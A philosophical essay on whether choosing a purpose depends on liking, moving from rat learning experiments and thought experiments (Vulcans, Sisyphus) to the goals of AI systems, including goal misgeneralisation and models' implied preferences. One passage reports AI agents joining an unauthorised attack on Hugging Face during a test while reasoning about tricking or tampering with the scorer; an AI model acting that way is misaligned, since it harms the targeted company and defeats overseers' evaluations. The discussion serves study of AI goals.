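Experiments by the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson suggest that liking matters most when an animal is learning what a goal is worth. In a study published in 1992 and described in *Animal emotion*, Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food that was new to them, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all with the lever disconnected, so that they couldn't learn from the results of pressing. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had already eaten the food while hungry before the test.

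The same thing happens in reverse. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets, then ate until they were no longer hungry. They kept pressing as much as hungry rats did unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes a similar experiment with thirst, in which hungry rats learned that one action produced pellets and another produced sugar solution. When they became thirsty, they worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports this kind of learning in mice, although the groups in its first comparison had only five and eleven animals.

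These results need some explaining, because a hungry rat already needs food and has already learned that the lever produces it. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argue that hunger and thirst control such actions in two ways. Sights and sounds that the animal associates with food can spur it on directly. But the animal also has to learn from experience what the food is worth to it in its present state. Their explanation of how it learns this has four steps:

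1. Hunger makes the food more pleasant to eat.
2. The rat experiences this when it eats the food while hungry.
3. It comes to assign the food a higher value when it is hungry.
4. It combines this value with what it has learned about the lever, and presses more.

On this account, the pleasure of eating gives the goal its value. Something similar seems to happen to children. The blog post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes some who get grumpy when they miss a meal but don't realise they are hungry until they take a bite and are astonished.

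The experiments fit the first claim in premise 3 well, but they don't prove it even for rats. Eating a pellet also fills the stomach and provides energy, so a rat might learn that pellets end hunger without pleasure playing any part. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how good a food tastes without changing what it does for the body. Even if the taste is what matters, the rat's response to it could be unconscious.

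Habit is another complication. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that the effect of eating the pellets while not hungry depended on how much training the rats had had. After long training, the effect became reliable only when the researchers gave the rats more opportunity to eat the pellets in that state. A rat that presses out of habit may not be pursuing the food at all, so we can infer little from its pressing about how much it values the food.

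Rats can also pursue something they have never enjoyed. In the experiment that gives the blog post its title, rats learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before researchers squirted unbearably salty water into their mouths. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The rats went straight to the lever, although salt that strong had only ever been unpleasant for them. One way to reconcile the results is to distinguish approaching a signal from working for a result. As *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* notes, responses to signals can change as soon as an animal becomes hungry or thirsty, whereas actions such as pressing a lever usually can't.

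Choosing a career is more like working for a result, so the lever experiments are the better guide to it. But people also adopt ends they can't sample first, such as a world without malaria. A defender of premise 3 could say that people who work for such a world like the thought of it, since liking includes a positive response to something imagined. The rat experiments can't support this reply, because nobody has shown that imagining a pellet has the same effect on rats as eating it.

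### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear news or music and gets no pleasure from turning them on. Declan Smithies uses this case to argue that reasons for action come from *affect*, meaning feelings with a positive or negative quality, such as pleasure, pain and sadness. According to Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, Smithies thinks the man has no good reason to turn on radios and doesn't really desire to.

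The case helps a defender of premise 3, because the man is moved to act but seems to have no reason to. Believing that silent radios are bad might give him one. Smithies replies that an unjustified belief can't justify an action, and that a justified belief only passes on justification it got from something else. We would then have to ask what that source was. Pleasure seems a better place to end the search for justification. Someone who says she got into the bath because the warm water felt lovely doesn't seem to owe anyone a further reason.

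The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this argument. He thinks the radio man does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him some reason to do so, though not an especially good one. He also points out that the same argument would apply to mathematics, where people have justified beliefs that aren't based on feelings. Some mathematical beliefs may need no further support, or mathematical beliefs may support one another. Beliefs about what is worth doing could work the same way.

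The comparison with mathematics shows that a chain of reasons doesn't have to end in a feeling. It helps less in deciding which beliefs about ends are justified, because mathematicians agree far more about mathematics than people do about how to live. But this disagreement doesn't show that a nurse lacks a ground when she says she took up the work because suffering matters. If she has one, premise 3 is too narrow.

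### Duty and depression

The woman who visits her father on Sundays says she goes because she ought to. A defender of premise 3 might say that she must like being a good daughter, or dislike feeling guilty. This is true of some people. We could test whether guilt is her reason by offering her a pill that removes it. Guilt was her reason if she takes the pill and stays home, but not if she takes it and still visits, or refuses it because she wants to go on caring about what she owes him. In any case, she would feel guilty about staying home only if she already thought she should go, so guilt can't explain why she thinks so.

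Chalmers calls desires like hers "Kantian", because they rest on a judgement that something is important, and contrasts them with "Humean" desires, which rest on affect. He admits that the labels may not match what the two philosophers thought, and quotes a lecture in which Kant said that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would know about objects "without being moved by them". Kant's remark supports premise 3.

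A defender could also say that the woman cares about her father because she loved being with him as a child. Her end would then have started from liking, even though she no longer enjoys the visits. This is plausible for her, but some duties have no such history. A man who returns a stranger's wallet has never liked the stranger and may never have enjoyed returning anything.

People with anhedonia, a symptom of major depression, provide another test. Their ability to feel pleasure is greatly reduced, though some researchers think a loss of motivation is more important to the symptom. A depressed father may enjoy nothing for months and still get his children to school every morning. So a person can pursue an end without liking it at the time. But the father probably enjoyed his children's company before he became ill, so his case doesn't show that someone who had never liked anything could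 have ends.

No known person seems to fit that description. Chalmers discusses Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of good feelings, so she could still base her choices on what she likes.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

Since no real person is a suitable example, Chalmers imagines a *philosophical Vulcan*, a conscious being that can perceive, think and act but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He takes the name from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans in the series have emotions and learn to control them. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment, but it could still spend its life on science or on helping those around it because it judged these things important.

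Chalmers introduced Vulcans to argue that a being can matter morally without being able to feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests that nothing in a Vulcan's life may be good or bad for it in the most basic way, and that this would be a strong reason to give it feelings if we could. But whether a Vulcan can choose an end is a separate question from whether anything is good for it. Things may be good for a plant even though it chooses nothing, and perhaps a Vulcan could choose a career in physics that wasn't good for it.

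If Vulcans, creatures with no capacity for affect, are possible, then choosing an end need not depend on felt pleasure. Some philosophers deny that Vulcans are possible because they think a desire is partly a disposition to feel pleased when one gets what one wants. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that give them no pleasure. He also cites Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, and says that if motivation can occur without affect, it is hard to see why it couldn't occur in a creature incapable of it.

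This last step is harder to justify than it seems. Berridge and Robinson's rats without dopamine liked sugar but didn't pursue it, whereas a Vulcan would have to pursue things without liking them. Cravings are a closer match, but smokers and drug users had feelings before they had cravings. If Dickinson and Balleine are right, a rat's goals get their value from what it has enjoyed. An adult who lost all feeling might carry on with her research because she was already convinced that it mattered, but a creature that had never felt anything would need to get its convictions some other way.

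Even without feelings, Vulcan parents could teach their children that knowledge is important, and natural selection could have favoured Vulcans who judged that their children's lives mattered. This description isn't contradictory, so having ends doesn't by definition require having feelings. The evidence from rats nevertheless suggests that real animals get many of their goals through liking.

A defender of premise 3 might say that the Vulcan does like science, because it responds positively to the thought of a discovery and this response guides what it does, as liking would. But if believing that something is important is enough for liking it, the premise is true by definition. If liking instead requires a response, felt or not, that is more than this belief, the Vulcan likes nothing but can still choose.

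### Whether things are good because people like them

A boatbuilder who admires a hull will say that he likes it because it is well made. Pistachio ice cream, by contrast, is a good flavour for his daughter because she likes it. If she didn't, it would be odd to tell her that she had overlooked its merits. If choosing an end is like admiring a hull, the chooser likes the end because it is good, so premise 3 stops the chain of reasons one step too early.

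The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks that valuing ultimately came before value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she begins with the influence of natural selection on what people value. Almost everyone thinks that they have reason to do what will keep them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. A creature with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack its young, and would leave few descendants. These judgements grew out of simpler tendencies shared with other animals. A bird, for example, may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks.

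Street argues against the *realist*, who holds that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes to them are. The realist has to explain how natural selection is related to these truths. If there is no relation, selection has pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with what is really good, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if many of them were right. If the realist says instead that selection favoured ancestors who could detect what is good, biologists have a simpler explanation of why, for example, parents care about their children. Parents who cared left more descendants, and that would have happened whether or not caring was really good.

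Street avoids the problem by making value depend on attitudes. She says nothing was valuable before there was life. Creatures began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they had recognised any existing value, so valuing came before value. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, because a judgement may not withstand scrutiny in light of everything else they value. For example, someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment may be mistaken by his own standards.

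Street therefore answers "somewhere in between" when she asks whether people value things because they are valuable, or whether things are valuable because people value them. The boatbuilder can be right that the hull was good before he saw it, because it met standards that he already accepted. But if nobody had ever minded drowning or getting wet, those standards would not exist.

This gives some support to premise 3, since it implies that everyone starts with values they didn't choose, though not that everyone starts with liking. Street's "valuing" includes desires, feelings of approval and judgements, and the bird's pull towards its chicks sounds more like wanting than liking. Vulcans whose judgements had evolved would fit her theory just as well as people do.

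### Pain and pleasure

Many realists think pain is their best case, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what they mean by pain. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a drug that goes further and makes a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He still has a good reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk. But it isn't plausible that the sensation in itself gives him a reason to get rid of it.

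The realist could say that this man is no longer in pain, because a sensation is a pain only if the person who has it takes it as something to avoid or stop. Street replies that the badness of pain would then depend at least partly on the person's attitude to the sensation. She thinks the same argument applies to pleasure. The feeling of warm water would give a bather no reason to stay in the bath if she didn't respond to it as something to prolong.

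A realist can accept this and say that it was never in dispute. Realists hold that what is good or bad doesn't depend on people's *beliefs* about it, but they can agree that the badness of a pain depends on the person minding it. A man who convinced himself that his toothache wasn't bad would be wrong for as long as it hurt. This is a good reply to the argument about pain, but it doesn't explain how people came to be right about anything else.

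It also gives liking a special place. If liking and disliking can make some things good or bad without anyone judging them so, a chain of reasons can naturally end with them. The woman in the bath could end her reasons with liking, but the woman who visits her father couldn't, because she has never claimed that the visits are pleasant.

### Finding out what one likes

People seem to discover what they like. A twenty-year-old may be sure that she would love nursing and find after two weeks on a ward that she dreads going in. She may have pictured the work wrongly, or pictured it correctly but misjudged how she would feel about it. Talking to nurses can correct the first mistake, but she may have to try the work to correct the second. Balleine's hungry rats were in a similar position. Their bodies were already disposed to respond more strongly to the pellets, but this did not affect their pressing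 until they ate some.

But trying a thing can change whether a person likes it. Someone who comes to enjoy coffee after drinking it every morning for a month has acquired a taste, and it would be misleading to say she discovered that she had liked coffee all along. If she drank it for that purpose, she has some claim to have chosen the taste.

She chose to keep drinking coffee, but whether she would come to like it was not up to her. Some people drink it for years and never do. If people could directly choose what they like, anyone with a dull job could decide to enjoy it.

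People can also try to lose a taste. A heavy drinker might ask a doctor for a drug that makes him sick whenever he drinks, hoping to learn to dislike the taste of whisky as Berridge and Robinson's rats learned to dislike a taste they associated with illness. He would be using research on learned dislikes to change himself, and he would have a reason to do so, such as wanting to keep his family.

A defender of premise 3 will point out that both people started with something they already cared about. The coffee drinker may have wanted to join her colleagues at their morning break, and the man cares about his children. They may have cultivated some of these attachments too, but the process must have begun with tastes they did nothing to shape, such as a newborn's preference for sugar over quinine.

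Even so, people can choose some of their likings indirectly, though never all of them. By the time she is forty, a woman's tastes may owe as much to her decisions about what to try and whom to spend time with as to anything she was born with. The claim that "nobody chooses what to like" is therefore too strong.

The other claim in premise 3 needs a larger change. The examples of duty and the Vulcans suggest that the ground of a choice can be something the chooser values without liking it. The premise should say that the ground of a choice ultimately depends on something the chooser likes or values without having chosen to. This still supports the conclusion that nobody's choice of a purpose rests entirely on things they chose. But it doesn't show that a system that likes nothing is unable to choose a purpose, because the system might still value something.

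### Sisyphus and the gods' drug

If likings can come from natural selection, upbringing or a month of coffee, someone else could put them there on purpose. Richard Taylor, the philosopher who criticised the feedback theory of purpose in 1950, later described such a case in *The Meaning of Life* (1967). In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor considers this a perfect picture of a meaningless existence. He thinks it would be no less meaningless if the stone were a pebble, or a different stone each time, but that the work would have a point if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple.

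Taylor then imagines that the gods, out of perverse mercy, put a substance into Sisyphus's veins that makes him long to roll stones. Everything on the hill happens as before, and no temple appears. But Sisyphus is now certain to get the one thing he wants, for ever. His life now has a meaning for him, though it is still pointless to an onlooker.

Taylor first treats this as a poor substitute for the temple, but he changes his mind. Once the temple was finished, Sisyphus would have nothing to do but look at it for eternity, and he would be infinitely bored. Taylor concludes that the meaning of a life comes from within, from a person's interest in what he is doing. He says the same of birds that fly across the world and back every year. Keeping them in a comfortable cage would not benefit them, because they are moved to fly.

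Taylor describes the effect of the substance as an impulse and an obsession, which rolling a stone satisfies only for a moment. That sounds like wanting, but Sisyphus presumably also enjoys the work, since Taylor says that he seems to himself to have entered heaven. Wanting is enough to keep him rolling stones, but if he didn't also like it, he might resemble the smoker who gets no pleasure from his cigarettes, and the gods' gift would be a second punishment rather than a mercy.

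We may still doubt that the purpose is his own. It passes one test, because he would go on rolling stones if the gods forgot about him. The fact that he didn't choose the desire can't count against it either, since nobody chose the likings they began with. The gods gave him the desire deliberately, which may explain our doubt and may be a reason to blame them, but it doesn't seem to affect whose purpose it is. His enthusiasm for stones would be just as strange if a spider bite had put the same substance into his blood by accident.

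A better explanation is that the substance leaves Sisyphus with nothing else to care about. Taylor says that rolling stones is his "one desire in life". If he also missed his family and his city, he could ask whether the stones were worth his time. He might decide that they were, in which case his devotion would be much like the boatbuilder's. Or he might long to go home but find that he couldn't stop, which would make it an addiction. Neither can happen in Taylor's story. The only reason Sisyphus will never object to his purpose is that the gods have left him no other desire on which to base an objection.

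## Whose goals artificial systems pursue

The gods gave Sisyphus the desire they meant him to have. Engineers who train an artificial system have less control. They can reward it for some results and not others, but it may come to pursue something none of them intended. The people who use it also bring their own purposes.

### Four purposes in one system

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Its engineers let a program answer thousands of sample questions, pay people to rate the answers, and adjust the program so that it gives more answers like those with high ratings. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens whatever led to good results. Once the chatbot is running, four purposes may be present:

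- The shop's managers intend it to solve customers' problems.
- The reward favours answers that raters like.
- A customer asks it for a refund on a kettle.
- The chatbot has come to produce long apologies, because raters happened to like them.

The managers and the customer have purposes in the ordinary sense. The reward has a purpose only because the engineers use it to stand in for what the managers want, and it can be a poor substitute. It is harder to say whether the chatbot pursues apologies or merely has a habit of apologising.

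### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these purposes in a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a program on many different levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

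The engineers rewarded the program for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. But while the coin lay at the end of every level, running right earned the same reward and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The program kept its skill but used it to go to the wrong place, whereas a program that fell into the first pit would have lost its skill.

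The number of coins collected can hide the failure, because a program that runs to the right will bump into some coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a good deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for their agent to cope with coins anywhere. In all of these experiments, the engineers wanted the same thing and the coin earned the reward, but what the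 programs learned to pursue varied with where the coins had been. So neither the engineers' intention nor the reward rule can settle which goal a program learns.

"Running right" is also only one description of what the program had learned, since it might have learned to run to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The program reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the program also had a *critic*, a part that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps correct the program's moves during training. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. An investigator who had looked for the program's goal in the critic would have concluded that the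 goal was to reach the wall. If one ignores the critic and defines the goal as whatever the moves aim at, the goal begins to look like a summary of how the program moves and not something it has stored.

Sometimes the engineers' intention is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the engineers meant it to find lines, but not if they meant yellow things. They might never have considered the question, in which case there would be no fact about which they intended, and the program could not have got it wrong.

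In a third game, the program behaved something like a miser. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test the ratio was reversed. The program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Schmidtz's Kate started with a career as her end and came to pursue surgery, the means to it, for its own sake, whereas the program may never have had opening chests as a goal.

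Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a system that heads for the wrong place counts as having a goal. They took routes across a small grid and compared how likely each route was if the system was heading for a particular square with how likely it was if the system was following a fixed rule with no target. The probability of being goal-directed was above 0.999 both for a program that always went where the goal had been in training and for one that went to the right place. It was about 0.07 for a program that had memorised a single route and got stuck if it started anywhere else.

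### Goblins

OpenAI's ChatGPT models developed a stranger habit, this time because of a problem with the reward: they mentioned goblins too often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after the company launched GPT-5.1. Most came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one of the rewards used in training gave higher scores to responses with creature words than to similar responses without them. OpenAI had wanted a nerdy style and users had wanted answers to their questions, but neither had wanted goblins.

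The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. According to OpenAI, later training can reinforce a verbal tic, especially if engineers reuse the model's own responses as training material. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so this is not good evidence of a preference that outlived its reward. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that, in its coding app, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

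If the models had the goal of mentioning goblins, we would expect some persistence. They might steer a conversation about tax towards folklore, or respond to the instruction by writing about small green people who live in caves. The published figures show how often the word appeared, not whether the models made any effort to use it. They are what we would expect from a habit, like that of a person who says "basically" in every sentence without wanting to. So even when a system regularly does something that nobody intended, the fourth place on the list can be empty or contain only a habit.

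Some systems write out their reasoning, which provides another kind of evidence about their goals. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, although, according to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), they recognised that this was out of scope for their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the reason they most often wrote down was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. A motive stated this way is easier to believe than one inferred from actions alone, because it is specific and comes before the action. An observer is still ascribing the goal, however, because the written reasoning is also behaviour to be interpreted and may leave out part of what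 produced the action.

### Are all the goals of software derived?

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, thinks that all the ends of AI systems come from outside them. He compares these systems with Aristotle's bed. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but it has no natural tendency to maximise a reward or serve a customer, just as wood has no natural tendency to be slept on. An oak is different, because growing, feeding itself and reproducing are part of what it is to be an oak.

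Fourie expects these outside purposes to conflict. Computer chips are the material for a data centre, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a service that an institution runs. Different people can impose different ends at each level, and the resulting system may behave in ways that none of them specified.

Fourie explains some unplanned behaviour with Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*. A house requires bricks and beams, though nothing makes them necessary in themselves. Similarly, if engineers reward a system for long-term planning and somebody then runs it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to succeed, though no one told it to. Fourie attributes other unplanned behaviour to coincidence, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

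The CoinRun program doesn't fit easily under either heading. Hypothetical necessity explains why it learned to run right, because it had to do so in training to get the coin. But once the researchers move the coin, running past it no longer serves an end that anyone imposed. Coincidence explains why the training levels misled the program, but not why it runs right so reliably. The comparison with the man at the market would work only if he started going there every week to look for debtors. Fourie could deny that the program has a goal of running right, since he regards talk of what AI systems pursue as a description of how they function. But if he allows it a goal, "derived" is the wrong word for it. The engineers caused the program to run right but didn't give it that purpose, just as a painter who trips on a staircase causes the stain but doesn't give it a meaning.

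Another reason to say that software has no purposes of its own is that it doesn't maintain itself. A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Technicians replace the chips it runs on when they fail, and a company pays for the electricity. The file can sit on a disk for ten years and come out unchanged, while a lizard left inactive that long would die. On the account that bases functions on self-maintenance, nothing in the model has a function of its own. A popular model's answers attract customers whose fees pay for the electricity, so one might object that the model does keep itself going. But it is the company that maintains itself in this way, and the model is one of its parts.

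This is a good argument about functions, but it is less clear that it applies to ends. The boatbuilder's devotion to boats doesn't keep him alive, and a hunger striker's end may kill her. If people can have ends that do nothing for their survival, something with no survival to look after might have ends too. Jonas would have said that the hunger striker has ends only because she is the kind of creature that needs food. But he also thought that purposes require an inner life, and anyone who relies on that has to address whether the machine has one, which then matters more than whether it repairs itself.

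### Goals that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for a machine's goals in how it learned. He starts by comparing AlexNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, with DQN, which plays Atari video games.

Engineers trained AlexNet by *supervised learning*. For each picture, it gave a probability for each category, and the training procedure then used the right label to adjust its internal connections so that the right answer became a little more likely. In the trained program, some internal pattern occurs with pictures of pandas and produces the answer "panda" because it occurred with them in the past. Butlin points out that this satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency, as the robot that learned to retreat from landslides did. He thinks the conditions must be too weak, because AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

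DQN learned by reinforcement, from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told it the right move. A move can also earn nothing and still be necessary for a high score later, so DQN has to take account of what its moves lead to. It does so with an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow from making a certain move in a certain situation. After each move it corrects this estimate in the direction of an error:

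*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its estimate for the move it has just made. Suppose that fetching a key earns nothing, and that using it to open a door earns 10 points and ends the game. Both estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error.

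| Attempt | Error for fetching the key | New estimate | Error for opening the door | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

After three attempts the program rates fetching the key at 4.5, although fetching a key has never itself earned a point. It has learned to fetch the key because of what comes next. AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next.

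Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its situation, through a process sensitive to the *instrumental value* of its responses, meaning what they contribute to success over a whole episode. He thinks this learning also gives rise to goals. It preserves moves because they contribute to reward, much as natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped. But the whole program makes the moves, so the standard of success applies to the program and not just to one of its parts.

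On this view, history matters even when behaviour is the same. Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second program to copy it. Butlin says that the imitator wouldn't be an agent, and he accepts that Swampman wouldn't be one either at first. Many people will find this hard to believe, since the two programs would play every game identically. But Butlin counts a program that has stopped learning as an agent, because its moves still come from the right kind of process. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) hold in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that an agent's rules for processing information must themselves keep changing as a result of its own activity, a condition that such a program seems to fail.

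In 2022 Butlin judged that language models trained only to predict the next word weren't agents, because in that training a model's guess about one word doesn't affect what it reads next. He noted that some developers already followed this training with reinforcement learning, which has since become standard. A model that has learned, from a reward at the end, to run code, read the error message and try again would seem to pass his test for agency.

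The CoinRun program passes it too, but Butlin's account differs from that of Langosco and colleagues on what its goal is. Langosco and colleagues say the program competently pursues the end of the level. On Butlin's account, the program learned to run right because doing so led to reward, and the reward was for the coin. Running past the coin would then be a failure by the program's own standard, just as a kidney that holds the wrong amount of water fails by a standard that comes from its ancestors.

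Langosco and colleagues mention a parallel that counts against the historical answer. Evolution favoured leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love. Few of us would say that a couple who decide not to have children are failing at their own goal. If history doesn't determine the couple's goal, it is hard to see why it should determine the program's. Butlin can accept this, because he says his account isn't meant to describe what a person has in mind when she acts. His account would then explain what the program's moves are for, while the experiments with moved coins and permeable walls are better evidence of what the moves aim at, though neither is quite what the engineers wanted.

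### Programs that set their own tasks

Some writers think that the newest systems do more than learn a goal. According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), an article from the BI Norwegian Business School, "agentic" AI systems generate and revise their own goals, and so have a *synthetic teleology* that goes beyond what their designers intended. The article expresses the process as a formula:

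*G*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*G*ₜ, *S*ₜ, Δ, *E*ₜ)

A system's next goal depends on its present goal, what it has found out about its situation, the gap between the result it wanted and the one it got, and constraints such as a budget or safety rules. For example, a program that reviews scientific literature sets out to write a survey of agentic AI in finance, searches the databases, and finds very few papers. The gap between the survey it planned and the evidence available is large, so it decides to write about agentic AI in general, with a section on finance.

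The program changed its task for a reason, the shortage of papers, so in Ullmann‐Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms it was choosing rather than picking. But it is doubtful that it chose an end. A human assistant who made the same suggestion would be trying to give her employer something as close as possible to what he had asked for. She would have revised the means, or her idea of a useful survey.

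The program's purpose must also involve more than closing the gap between its goal and its result, because the easiest way to close that gap is to lower the goal. A program that found few papers on finance could change its goal to producing a blank page and succeed at once. Something else has to make the general survey a better revision than the blank page. In the example, this is presumably the constraint of relevance together with the rule *f* for revising goals, neither of which the program set. The article concedes that this kind of self-regulation differs from an organism's work of staying alive and offers "computational coherence" instead, but that standard wouldn't rule out the blank page, which is also coherent.

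Other programs really would pick. If the review program finds two equally good databases and has time for only one, it can take either, and it has a reason to take one rather than neither. If an engineer writes a program that draws a topic at random from an encyclopaedia and starts work on it, the draw isn't even picking unless the program in some sense prefers having a topic to having none. The program could still do thorough work on the topic it drew, such as medieval bridges. The nurse whose career began with a coin toss later found grounds for staying in it, so the question would be whether anything comparable happened to the program after the draw.

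A program could also change its final goal for a reason. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) discusses the *Gödel machine*, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including its criterion for success, but only after proving that the change is an improvement by its present criterion. It would therefore adopt a second goal on the basis of its first, which would come from whoever wrote the code.

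Hegelich and colleagues, most of whom work for the company GaiaLogic, want to escape this limit. They say that today's language models depend entirely on prompts and can't generate a direction of their own. They propose a system with a built-in directive to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones have nothing more to offer. This directive resembles Kate's maieutic end. She wanted a career before she wanted to be a surgeon, and the system would similarly have a directive to find purposes before it had any particular one. Its designers would have chosen the directive, but that is no reason to think less of its later purposes than of Kate's, since she probably didn't choose to want a career either. But Kate had some idea of what would make a career worth having, and a directive to find new purposes doesn't include any idea of what would make a purpose worth having.

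### Looking for a stored goal

These disputes might be easier to settle if researchers could find a goal inside a system and change it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores information about a goal and keeps it stable. It includes a research programme but no results yet.

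Such a test might begin with researchers who suspected that some units in the CoinRun program stored "the right-hand end" as its destination. They could set those units to the values the units would have if the destination were on the left. If the program then turned round, jumped the obstacles in the other direction and stopped at the left-hand edge, it would be reasonable to say that the researchers had found its goal. If it started jumping at random, they would only have disrupted the program. If they could find no units that redirected it, the program might have only a large collection of responses that all happen to lead right.

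This test would answer some of the doubts about goals that merely fit behaviour, because a description such as "it wants to do exactly what it does" gives researchers nothing to alter. It matters that the test includes the change in behaviour, since a program can contain a stored value that looks like a goal but doesn't govern its moves, as with the critic that favoured the wall. A successful test still wouldn't show whose goal it was, because a thermostat's dial would pass even though a person chooses the setting.

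### What language models prefer

Language models can answer questions about what they would prefer, so researchers have studied their preferences much as economists study people's. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues described 500 possible outcomes in words and made models choose between them in pairs. They then tried to assign each outcome a number so that the numbers would predict the choices. This would not work well if a model answered at random. The predictions were more accurate for larger and more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were also rarer in these models, and in the largest their estimated probability fell below 1 per cent.

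In one disturbing result, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. A model might well deny this if asked directly.

The design makes it easy to read too much into such rankings. Models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for valuing two lives equally, so some of their answers may have been arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and counted a model as indifferent if it always chose the first option. This corrects for a habit of answering "A", but not for a slight and meaningless lean towards one country's name. A few such leans, added up over many comparisons, can look like a considered view.

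Even a coherent ranking isn't evidence of wanting. The student who never opened his Latin textbook could have compared the worth of fifty school subjects without contradicting himself. Models learn from a great deal of writing in which people say what is better than what, and consistency helps them produce more of it well. Their choices are therefore better evidence about what a model will judge good than about what it is motivated to get.

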